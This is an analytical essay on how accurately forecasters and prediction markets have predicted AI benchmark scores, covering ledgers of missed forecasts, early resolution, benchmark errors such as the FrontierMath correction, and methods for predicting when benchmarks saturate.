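| 30 December 2030 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 100% |
| 1 January 2031 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 50% |

She seems to have given even odds, until the last day, to things that always happen. Three independent events with even odds all happen only one time in eight, but this count could only have shown three Yeses out of three.

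One remedy is to wait until the deadline and score all the questions that share it together. Another is to compare the number of events that have happened with the number the forecaster expected by that date. Suppose three of ten have happened by the end of 2026. If she had given each a 30% chance of happening by then, three is the number she expected. If she had given each a 10% chance, three or more would happen only about 7% of the time, assuming the events are independent, so the count would be some evidence that her probabilities were too low.

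Forecasts of a score on a fixed date behave in the same way, because a record never falls. A forecast is proven too low as soon as the record passes it, but it can't be proven too high until the deadline. In March, Cotra reviewed her forecasts for the end of 2026 under the subtitle "Revisiting a prediction ten months early". Todd reviewed his in October, when the one he thought he might have set too high, $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies, was still open. The underestimates in both reviews are real, but overestimates can't be confirmed before January.

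The effect is extreme when deadlines are very distant. The Metaculus question *AI wins IOI gold medal* (qumeric, 2022) concerns a gold medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. It was due to close at the end of 2079 but resolved in February 2025. *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (Metaculus, 2021) concerns the mathematical olympiad and closes in 2100. It was still open in late 2025, so a search for resolved questions at that time would have found only the first.

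An early Yes can still be surprising. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If the chance was the same each year for fifteen years, it was about 6% in the first year. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement therefore came much sooner than the forecast suggests, even considering that only a Yes could have settled the question so early.

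The Persuasion Tournament's olympiad question did enter the scored set because of this effect. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The olympiad question asked in which year an AI would win gold, so it was included only because an AI had just won. The questions on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY asked for benchmark scores, so they could be resolved whether progress was fast or slow. Without the olympiad question, the superforecasters' average probability for the actual outcomes rises from 9.7% to 12.2%, and the experts' from 24.6% to 30.0%. Early resolution made the record look slightly worse, but it does not explain the low forecasts.

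Good scores call for the same caution. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports an average Brier score of 0.146 for a 100-question tournament that Metaculus and the AI Index ran in 2019. That is much better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, but many of the questions had not yet resolved.

### A ledger of benchmark forecasts

The table below covers only forecasts whose deadlines have passed. A forecast counts as too low if the result exceeded its median by any amount.

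| Forecasters | Made in | Benchmarks | Due | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | August 2021 | MATH, MMLU, video, altered images | June 2022 | 3 | 1 |
| Hypermind | summer 2022 | MATH, MMLU | June 2023 | 2 | 0 |
| Metaculus | July 2022 | MATH, MMLU | June 2023 | 1 | 1 |
| Steinhardt | July 2022 | MATH, MMLU | June 2023 | 1 | 1 |
| Persuasion Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | MATH, MMLU, QuALITY | by mid-2025 | 3 | 0 |
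| Persuasion Tournament experts | 2022 | MATH, MMLU, QuALITY | by mid-2025 | 3 | 0 |
| AI Digest respondents | winter 2024–25 | RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, OSWorld, FrontierMath | end of 2025 | 4 | 1 |
| Ajeya Cotra | December 2024 | the same five | end of 2025 | 1 | 4 |
| Epoch AI's analyst | May 2025 | FrontierMath | end of 2025 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | | 18 | 9 |

Forecasts in Metaculus's AI Progress tournament were too low on benchmarks on average, and the Samotsvety team's forecast for MATH was far too low. But when Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the AI 2027 scenario, they found its forecasts were too high.

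Counting by group and period gives a less one-sided picture than the total does.

| Group | 2021–22: low | 2021–22: high | 2024–25: low | 2024–25: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind and Metaculus crowds | 6 | 2 | – | – |
| Superforecasters | 3 | 0 | – | – |
| Experts in the Persuasion Tournament | 3 | 0 | – | – |
| AI Digest respondents | – | – | 4 | 1 |
| Individual AI specialists | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
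| All | 13 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The forecasts from 2021 and 2022 were mostly too low, while those made around the start of 2025 were too high about as often as too low. But that balance depends on two people who weren't chosen at random. Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey, and the analyst volunteered an error. The survey's median forecast was still too low on four of the five benchmarks, though the difference was negligible on RE-Bench and FrontierMath.

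The crowds' underestimates were also larger than their overestimates. The largest underestimates were 38 points on MATH and 20 on Cybench, while the largest overestimate was 7 points, on SWE-bench Verified. Counting only how many forecasts were too low or too high therefore understates how far the crowds underpredicted.

Several more forecasts have proved too low before their deadlines, including the LEAP panel's on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, and Cotra's on METR's time horizon and the ECI. Forecasts about ForecastBench, which tests how accurately AI systems predict events, may soon prove too low as well. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Within months, the Forecasting Research Institute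 published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The ledger leaves out all of these forecasts because a forecast can't be proved too high before its deadline.

### When ten misses are really one

If the 16 forecasts of 2021 and 2022 had been unbiased and independent, 13 or more would have been too low only about 1% of the time. But they were far from independent, because twelve of them concern MATH or MMLU, and GPT-4 alone set both records that counted in June 2023.

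A standard formula shows how much this matters. If every pair of misses has a correlation of ρ, then n misses carry roughly as much information about the average error as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten misses with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent misses, and with a correlation of 0.9 they are worth 1.1. If the low forecasts of 2021 and 2022 really reflect two surprises, say Minerva and GPT-4, an unbiased forecaster had one chance in four of being too low both times.

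The same reasoning weakens the evidence that forecasters had improved by 2025. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey tend to rise together, perhaps because they depend on the same underlying ability. A somewhat faster year for AI would have raised all five results and made the respondents look biased toward low forecasts again.

Forecasters can still be biased when their misses share a cause. If nobody could have foreseen GPT-4, one surprise explains many misses, but if people expect every fast trend to slow down and it repeatedly doesn't, that expectation is a bias. Todd's halfway forecasts were reasonable in early 2025, when the faster trend was about a year old. They would have become biased if he had kept making them as the evidence accumulated, but he reports that he had corrected the mistake by the end of that year.

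### Low medians, narrow ranges and misread scores

People who complain that forecasters underestimate AI may mean that the medians are too low, that the ranges are too narrow, or that forecasters misjudge what a score implies about useful work. Each error needs a different correction. If five results land far above a forecaster's ranges and five land far below, she should widen the ranges and leave her medians alone.

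The 2021 Hypermind forecasts for MATH and MMLU had medians that were far too low, and the results fell outside the 90% ranges. In the AI Digest survey, the ranges for benchmarks were about the right width, but Epoch AI found that the 80% ranges contained the result only 57.7% of the time for AI companies' revenue and 73.0% of the time for public concern about AI. In the Metaculus series of 2019 and 2020, by contrast, Open Philanthropy saw very weak signs that forecasters had been too cautious on yes/no questions, giving probabilities too close to 50%.

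A forecaster can also predict a score correctly and be wrong about what it means. RE-Bench is meant to measure AI's ability to do machine-learning research, but Epoch AI notes that its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike work on a real codebase with millions of lines. On the olympiad medal, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that the AI systems solved only the easy and medium problems in 2025 and failed the one very hard problem. They had become more reliable at work they could already do. Someone who gave the medal a low probability may have missed a smaller change in ability than the headlines suggested.

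Of the three groups, superforecasters gave the earliest date for the ForecastBench milestone, but they doubted that reaching it would mean much. Their date reflected doubts about the test as well as expectations of AI. Good Judgment quotes them as saying that the human score dates from 2024, that many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, and that frequent testing gives some system a chance to pass by luck.

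AI's practical effects can lag far behind its test results. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger cites figures showing that the number of US radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. But some practical effects have come sooner than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and according to Todd the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and they have been right so far.

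### What would settle the question

The record of past forecasts supports adjusting general crowds' forecasts upward more than those of people who follow AI closely. General crowds set their benchmark medians too low in 2021 and 2022, while specialists more often set theirs too high in 2024 and 2025. The record doesn't justify raising every forecast by a fixed amount. Early results for 2026 favour the view that forecasters systematically underpredict, but they can't be weighed properly until the forecasts that were too high have also resolved.

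To settle the question, researchers would need to fix a set of forecasting questions and deadlines in advance and score every question, including those that attract no attention. They would also need to choose benchmarks by a rule rather than by fame, and keep each person's full probability distribution. LEAP comes closest to this, because experts, superforecasters and the public answer the same questions in repeated waves. Its researchers would need to score individuals as well as medians, since Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts. Questions on other subjects would show whether the same people underpredict only on AI.

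Such a record would also need to cover several years. Scores on different benchmarks rise together, so each year counts as little more than one observation. If an unbiased panel of forecasters has an even chance of being mostly too low in any one year, it would be mostly too low five years in a row about 3% of the time.

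## Why do benchmark questions resolve at once, or lose their meaning before the deadline?

A question writer usually looks up the current record, sets thresholds somewhat above it and then collects forecasts for several weeks. Records on difficult benchmarks rise in jumps, so a new model may pass the thresholds during those weeks or soon afterwards. Even if none does, the question can lose its meaning if the benchmark's makers correct the test or models solve nearly everything in it. Some forecasts that look foolish in hindsight answered questions that were unlikely to stay open and meaningful until their deadlines.

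### Fifteen programming problems

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel to forecast the best score on the problems rated hard in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% at the end of 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The median forecast for 2030 had come true five years early, and the question about 2026 could no longer resolve below 33%. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected faster progress, with a score of at least 60% by 2030.

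The hard set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader of the institute's post objected that the score exaggerated the improvement. The four best earlier models had each solved just one problem, but between them they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the problems that some model had already solved.

The question was about a single model's score, and going from one problem to five is a large step for a single model. But the objection shows that the old record of 1 in 15, or 7%, was a poor starting point. The median forecast of 14% is about two problems, fewer than existing models had already solved collectively.

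FrontierMath's Tier 4 followed a similar pattern. When the record was 9 of 48 problems, 13 had been solved by at least one model, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The next record holder, GPT-5.2 Pro, solved 15, which brought the pooled total to 17. GPT-5.4 Pro then solved 18. Both times, the new record was closer to the earlier pooled total than to the previous record.

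Luck also matters more on a small test. A model with a 20% chance of solving each of 15 problems will solve five or more about 16% of the time. A 95% confidence interval around GPT-5.2's score runs from about 15% to 58%, so its true success rate could have been close to the median forecast for 2026. Luck is a less likely explanation for the record of 53% that Benjamin Todd reported. If that score was also on 15 problems, the record-setting model solved eight, and a model with a 20% chance on each problem would solve eight or more less than 1% of the time.

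### The market on FrontierMath Tier 4

Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* copies a question from AI Digest's survey for 2026. Its prices on two dates in the first half of the year were as follows.

| Best score by the end of 2026 | 23 February | 9 May |
|---|---|---|
| below 30% | 1% | 1% |
| 30–40% | 4% | 3% |
| 40–50% | 11% | 8% |
| 50–60% | 23% | 15% |
| 60–70% | 26% | 30% |
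| 70–80% | 22% | 27% |
| 80–90% | 9% | 12% |
| 90% or more | 4% | 4% |

The record rose from 31% to about 40% between those dates, but the median forecast rose only from about 64% to 68%. Traders put the chance of a score of 90% or more at 4% on both dates.

Two days after the second date, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June, and Bogaart and colleagues reported 88% on Tier 4 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 the same day. GPT-6 Astra later scored 97.6%. According to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 41 private problems when Epoch AI tested it on 29 September.

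Better models and the correction both contributed to this rise, and we can separate their effects by comparing the scores of systems tested on both versions. If the 19 problems that Epoch AI corrected or removed were all among the 48 private ones, 29 private problems did not change. A system that solved k problems on the old version should then score k/29 on the new one, assuming it got no credit for the faulty problems and can solve the repaired ones as often as the rest.

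| System | Old version | Predicted for version 2 | Actual on version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 of 48 (15%) | 24% | 19.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17 of 48 (35%) | 59% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 19 of 48 (40%) | 66% | 78.0% |
| AI co-mathematician | 23 of 48 (48%) | 79% | 75.6% |

Most of these scores come from Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's comparison that relies partly on a secondary leaderboard. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives GPT-5.5 a slightly higher score, about 75%, on the new version. The old result for GPT-5 Pro adds one problem, which Epoch AI regraded in January, to the 13% in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* post.

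The simple prediction works fairly well. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro gained 12 to 14 points more than predicted, but the standard error of a score on 41 problems is about 7 points, and the settings may also have differed. GPT-5 Pro gained much less than the others because repairing a hard problem helps only a model that can solve it.

The AI co-mathematician, Google's system of cooperating agents, held the old record of 48% and scored 75.6% on the corrected version. GPT-6.1 Sol's 100% is 52 points above the old record, so about 28 of those points came from the correction and 24 from better models. The split is approximate because the AI co-mathematician's original run had no limit on computing.

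The correction also changes how to judge the traders, who on 9 May gave a 73% chance to scores of 60% or more. That was too low for the corrected test that Epoch AI published in June. It was far too high for the version that existed when they traded, because that version's ceiling was probably around 60%.

How the question resolves therefore depends on which version counts. The market's rules accept an updated version "with comparable difficulty", and Eli Lifland has the final say. If he accepts version 2, the top bracket wins. If he decides the repaired test is too different, the best known score that counts is 48%, and the winner is a bracket that traders priced at 8% in May. Accepting version 2 seems better, because most of the problems are the same and the purpose was to measure mathematical ability, but he could justify either decision.

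The Metaculus question *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* had a September 2026 deadline and included Tier 4. Metaculus annulled the Tier 4 part, presumably because of the new version. The parts about other benchmarks resolved normally, including the one about the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which resolved at 91%.

### Questions that models overtook early

Several other questions were settled, or nearly so, long before their deadlines.

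| Question | Opened | Record at opening | Threshold passed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 30% on FrontierMath | November 2024 or later | 2%, or about 25% after o3 | by 31 January 2025 | end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon over 10 hours | late December 2025 | 4.8 hours | 20 February 2026 | end of 2026 |
| At least 80% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | late December 2025 | 18.8% | 12 June 2026 | end of 2026 |

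Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved Yes eleven months early only because it did not require a score from Epoch AI's own tests, in which the record was still 25% in August 2025. If the question had required one, it would have stayed open for at least six more months, and its answer would have depended on a standard test instead of a company's own test.

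The other two thresholds were options in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, whose creator plans to settle most of the options around the end of the year. On 20 February, METR published an estimate of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (akimakimov, 2026, *AGI Progress Journal*). Its later estimate was about 12 hours, and both pass the 10-hour threshold. Two days after the first estimate, traders put the 10-hour option at 98.8%. The Tier 4 option was at 98.9% by 16 June. Traders in the bracket market had given the same outcome only 16% in early May.

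The METR result was less surprising than the Tier 4 result. At the pace of doubling every four months, the METR record would have passed 10 hours in a little over four months, so an early Yes was likely from the start. The Tier 4 threshold was more than four times the record, so traders could reasonably have doubted that any model would reach it.

### Thresholds that start from today's score

In January 2025 Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* offered five brackets: 2–5%, 5–10%, 10–20%, 20–30% and 30–100%. Four covered scores below 30%, which made sense only if the record stayed fairly close to its old value of 2%. By 18 January traders gave the top bracket an 89% chance, so the answer would convey about 0.6 bits of information, compared with 2.3 bits if the five brackets had been equally likely. The top bracket was also so wide that scores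 of 31% and 99% would have counted as the same answer.

Manifold opened a replacement with narrower brackets at the top, but the forecasts there were too high. In February, Manifold traders put the chance of a score of 45% or more at 74%, and the chance of the 40–45% bracket, where the result of 40.7% fell, at only 12%. Forecasts were also too high on Metaculus' question of the same title (2024), which opened on 4 December 2024, about two weeks before OpenAI announced o3. By 22 February, its 15 forecasters had a median of 65.7%, and the middle half of their combined distribution ran from 52% to 78%.

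A question writer who sees the record jump from 2% to 25% may therefore make the opposite mistake and set the next thresholds too high. The jump reflected a real improvement in AI's ability, but it did not mean the next year would bring another jump as large.

Even the score to extrapolate from was in dispute. The Manifold market counted a system only if it cost no more than paying people for equivalent work, and OpenAI had not published what o3's runs cost. Lifland first guessed that o3 could solve 8% of the problems at $20 per problem and 25% at $10,000, while people would need $200 and $1,000 per problem for the same scores. Interpolating between these costs on a logarithmic scale, o3 and people cost the same at a score of about 16%. With lower estimates of o3's costs, that score rose to about 24%. Forecasters who agreed on everything that had happened could therefore still start their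 extrapolations from scores eight points apart.

### Delays and models that already exist

The clarifications in Manifold's market for 2026 give 18.8% as the Tier 4 record on 21 December 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro had raised the record to 31% by 23 January, when Epoch AI adjusted the model's results after finding faults in two problems. AI Digest's survey for 2026 closed two days later, and anyone who relied on the December figure started 12 points too low.

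Tier 4's record rose four times between 21 December and the end of May, to 31%, 38%, 40% and 48%. That is about 0.75 new records a month. If new records arrive at random at this rate, the chance of at least one during a month's delay is

1 − e^(−0.75) ≈ 53%.

When a month passed between looking up the score and opening the question, the score was therefore out of date about half the time. The delay can be much shorter. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), about Humanity's Last Exam, opened on 6 February with a record checked four days earlier.

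When a survey stays open for a long time, its starting score can go out of date even if it was correct on the first day. According to the AI Futures Project, 138 people answered AI Digest's 2025 survey before the o3 announcement and 275 answered after it.

An up-to-date public score can still understate what companies already have. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that OpenAI's early score of more than 25% on FrontierMath came from an unreleased version of o3. An unreleased model's score can also overstate how well the released version will do. The released o3 later scored about 10% in Epoch AI's tests, though both the model and the set of problems had changed by then.

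A stronger example is Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos model. Bogaart and colleagues write that Anthropic gave partners access to a preview of Mythos in late March 2026. On 9 May, traders put the chance of a score of 80% or more on Tier 4 at 16%. By then, a model closely related to Fable 5 had been in use for about six weeks. The traders knew it existed, and METR had published a result for it on 8 May, but they had no Tier 4 score for it, though people inside Anthropic may have had one.

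Some outsiders also learn results early. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 before its release, so a few Epoch staff knew about the new record before most traders did. Everyone else saw the record jump suddenly when the score was published, even though the model's ability had not changed that day.

### Thresholds above the ceiling

Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* attracted 293 forecasters and resolved No. One consideration listed on its page was that the benchmark's error rate was probably 10%. That would cap scores at about 90%, so exceeding 85% would have been difficult but possible.

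The true error rate was much higher. For Tiers 1–3, Epoch AI's changelog lists 123 of the 300 problems as corrected and 5 as removed. If an honest system lost the mark on every faulty problem, it could have scored at most (300 − 128)/300, or about 57%, so it could not have passed 85% however good it was at mathematics.

The question would probably have resolved No on a correct test as well. The record at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, which is 71% of the estimated ceiling, so the best system may already have been solving about that share of the sound problems. But the published score was less than halfway to the threshold.

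A related Manifold market has a threshold of 80% and accepts only the original FrontierMath benchmark, even if Epoch AI adds problems later. Its creator presumably wanted to stop harder problems from changing the question. But read strictly, the rule also excludes the correction, which leaves the threshold well above the ceiling.

### When the tasks run out

A question writer can ask whether METR's time horizon will exceed 20, 40 or 400 hours, but METR can measure it only with tasks that the best models sometimes fail.

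A simple version of METR's curve shows the difficulty. Suppose a model's odds of success double whenever the task becomes half as long. If its 50% time horizon is h hours, its chance of completing a task that takes people t hours is

h / (h + t).

A model with a 20-hour horizon would complete 91% of two-hour tasks, and one with a 60-hour horizon would complete 97%. On 16-hour tasks, they would complete 56% and 79%. With only five such tasks, the weaker model would complete 2.8 on average and the stronger one 3.9. Models with 20-hour and 60-hour horizons can therefore differ by just one task, and a single faulty task or lucky run could reverse their ranking.

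METR reached this point with Claude Opus 4.6. On 22 February, Manifold's traders gave a 90% chance of a time horizon above 20 hours by the end of the year, and a 72% chance of one above 40 hours. After METR warned in May about measurements above 16 hours, the answers depended on both how good the models were and whether METR could build longer tasks in time. In the same market, traders also gave a 72% chance that the market's creator would still consider the time horizon an important benchmark.

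METR added longer tasks in November, but if the new record is roughly 40 hours, small errors in the estimate could determine how the 40-hour question resolves. Adding tasks of this length is also slow and expensive. Having two people complete each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, and models would keep improving in the meantime.

Other questions stay open after a model has reached the benchmark's maximum score. The Tier 4 market runs until 31 December, but a model solved every private problem at the end of September, so the record on version 2 could not rise further. A dispute about the rules could still emerge in the last three months, but the score can no longer show further progress in mathematics.

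LEAP's forecast for 2030 has a different flaw, because LiveCodeBench Pro's problems keep changing. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that later models may score below 33% on later sets, but the question will still resolve at 33% or more. Since only the best score counts, one unusually easy set before 2031 could decide the answer, even if the best models did worse on every later set.

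## Can the date of saturation be predicted?

A question writer who knew roughly when a benchmark would saturate could avoid most of these problems. Forecasters can extrapolate from past record scores, predict scores from computing power or general ability, or count the tasks that at least one model has already solved. None of these methods gives a precise date. One that had done well on past data missed by three to seventeen months when its developers used it to forecast about a year ahead. All of them are much less reliable on a benchmark where systems still score only a few per cent.

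### Extending the curve of past records

The simplest method is to fit an S-curve to a benchmark's past record scores and their dates, then read off when the curve reaches, say, 90%. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* does this for tests in software, mathematics and biology. Epoch AI keeps only results that were plausibly the best of their time, and rescales them so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. It fits the curve against time alone, ignoring computing power and data. The curves come with 90% bands, but Epoch AI warns that the full uncertainty is larger.

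The predicted date depends on the kind of curve. A logistic curve, the S-curve in the formula given earlier, takes as long to go from 10% to 50% as from 50% to 90%. A Gompertz curve levels off more slowly, so going from 50% to 90% takes 57% longer than going from 10% to 50%. If a record score took a year to rise from 10% to 50%, it would reach 90% twelve months later on the logistic curve and nineteen months later on the Gompertz curve.

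Past records often can't show which curve is right. Krakauer fitted logistic, Gompertz and straight-line trends to the record scores on five benchmarks, including HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The table gives each trend's AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters (lower is better).

| Benchmark | Records | Logistic | Gompertz | Straight line | Ceiling of the best-fitting curve |
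|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 94% |
| GSM8K | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | none |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | none |
| HumanEval | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 104% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | 92% |

A difference of less than about 2 means little, so only MATH and GPQA Diamond give clear evidence against any of the trends. The best fit on MATH is a straight line, which must eventually pass 100%. The fitted ceiling for HumanEval is impossible, and the one for GPQA Diamond is almost the same as the 91.9% that Google had reported in November 2025. The record on GPQA Diamond has since reached 96.0%. Krakauer was describing past growth, not forecasting, but anyone who used the curve to predict when a model would score 95% would have concluded that none ever would. An audit of the benchmark's tasks is a better guide to its ceiling than a curve fitted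 to its scores.

Curves fitted to past scores are least useful before scores start to rise steeply. Suppose a forecaster fits a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% to two record scores, set six months apart on a benchmark of 100 tasks.

| First record | Record six months later | Further time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 82 months |
| 2% | 4% | 45 months |
| 2% | 5% | 33 months |
| 40% | 59% | 14 months |
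| 40% | 60% | 13 months |
| 40% | 61% | 12 months |

One more or one fewer solved task moves the predicted saturation date by one to three years when scores are near the bottom of the scale, but by a month when they are in the middle. If the ceiling is also unknown, early scores are even less useful for predicting the date, because a curve that will level off at 50% starts out almost exactly like one that will reach 100% somewhat later.

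Two S-curves fitted to similar data on METR's time horizon gave very different dates for when growth would start to slow. METR had found that its curve would start to flatten only far in the future. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted another S-curve to METR's data, found that the turning point had already passed, and concluded that a plateau was plausible. The longest measured time horizon has since grown from about five hours to about a working week.

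Forecasts fitted to the steep part of the curve have done better. In October 2025, the best score on Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath was 29%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) cites a projection of 70% in the first half of 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50% early that year. In June, The Decoder reported that Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on a corrected version of the benchmark. The projection therefore came true, but only on the corrected version. The original probably had a ceiling between 57% and 67%, so a score of 50% was 75–88% of the highest score a system could legitimately get.

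### From training compute to a score

Developers plan training runs in advance, so a reliable link between training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model) and benchmark scores would allow earlier forecasts. David Owen tested this in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). According to the summary of his paper in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), compute predicted the average score over many language tasks, but not the score on an individual task.

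One difficulty is that some developers get more ability than others from the same compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, dealt with this by measuring ability from test scores. They collected the results of 77 open models from 21 families on standard benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K. They then reduced each model's results to three numbers, S₁, S₂ and S₃, which together accounted for about 97% of the variation. S₁, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% by itself. If C is training compute, their model is

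logit(score) ≈ α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃, where each Sᵢ ≈ θᵢ log C + νᵢ.

For a given task, α and the β values are the same for every model, but the θ and ν values differ between families because some turn compute into ability more efficiently than others.

Ruan and colleagues fitted this to 47 weaker models and used it to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones on four tasks where earlier researchers had seen abilities appear suddenly. With more models, the sudden jumps became smooth S-curves, and scores barely above chance were often enough to predict where the steep part would begin. In a separate test, the method predicted GPT-4's scores as an agent from models that scored at least ten points lower. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and found in September that they worked well on 20 models released after that.

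This success doesn't contradict the table of early scores above, because Ruan and colleagues had dozens of models, could measure their ability on other tests, and weren't predicting dates. Their method can predict how a model with known results on standard benchmarks will do on a harder one, but not when such a model will arrive.

Later work has made predictions from compute more accurate, mostly for models whose developers publish the details. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a simple formula relates training compute directly to benchmark accuracy. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) instead trains a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from its progress so far in training. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic formulas.

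*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) is more relevant to saturation because it estimates the upper range of scores that models reach with a given amount of compute. The paper derives this upper boundary from older models and checks it on newer ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended share. In mathematics the boundary kept rising, so a forecast from compute alone would have been too low.

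The necessary data are no longer public for the leading models. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined 62 systems and found no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed 2026 release in the sample. Only seven of the 62 had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Outsiders could perhaps forecast the boundary for open models this way, but those models seldom set the record.

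### Six methods and their forecasts for 2026

Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods on the same 38 models and six benchmarks. Each method starts from either a model's release date or its training compute. Some use an S-curve to predict the benchmark score directly from that input. Others first use a straight line to predict general ability, then use an S-curve to predict the score from ability. The measure of ability is either Ruan and colleagues' weighted average of benchmarks or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers.

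They sorted the models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the earlier groups, and used it to predict the record scores in the next group. The table shows the root-mean-square error in percentage points, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses.

| Route to the score | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
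| Through Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through the weighted average of benchmarks | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Predicting a score directly from the date is the same as extending the curve of past records. Predicting general ability first reduced the error by about a third, probably because ability rises more steadily than the score on any one test. Knowing the compute did not help much, perhaps because a release date also reflects improvements in training methods. But there were few records to test on, and some test periods lasted only two months, so the small differences in the table may be due to chance.

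For their real forecasts, published in February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo rating from release date, then score from Elo rating, because nearly every leading model has an Elo rating. For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, they made a low forecast from results in their own simple scaffold and a high forecast that included the best public results. The high forecast is the one to compare with the record. For RE-Bench, they had only METR's results, from agents it had made little effort to optimise. The outcomes are those Epoch AI reported for AI Digest's survey.

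| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Record at the end of 2025 | Progress compared with the forecast curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 80.9% | 3 months behind |
| Cybench | 66% | 82% | 6 months ahead |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 | 17 months ahead |

The last column is a rough calculation from the dates Pimpale and colleagues gave for higher scores. On Cybench, for example, they expected the record to rise from 66% in January 2026 to 90% in December, a gain of 1.53 logits in eleven months. A score of 82% is 0.85 logits above 66%, so at that rate the record would reach it about six months after January.

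The typical error on the two percentage scores was 12 points, not much worse than the 9.5 points in the tests on past data. The RE-Bench forecast was much further off, but Pimpale and colleagues had warned that it might be too conservative. They expected a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The actual date fell inside that interval, but the interval was too wide to be very useful.

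The formula did not clearly beat people. The median forecasts in AI Digest's survey, made at about the same time, were slightly worse than the formula's on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench but far better on RE-Bench.

The predicted date depended heavily on the choice of input scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold, while the best public system using the model solved 62.2%. As a result, the high forecast put the benchmark at 90% around March 2026, and the low forecast put it there in January 2028.

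The record was still 80.9% in February 2026, when OpenAI dropped the benchmark. But *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (May 2026) found that the top five models were within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench, while their GPQA scores spread over 9.1 points. SWE-bench had therefore stopped separating the best systems at about the time Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 90%, although the actual score was lower. Predicting the date of a particular score is not enough to forecast saturation in that sense.

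### From the ECI to a date

The Epoch Capabilities Index can replace the Elo rating. Ho and colleagues tested an early version of it by predicting METR's time horizons for models they had left out of the fit. The index accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data.

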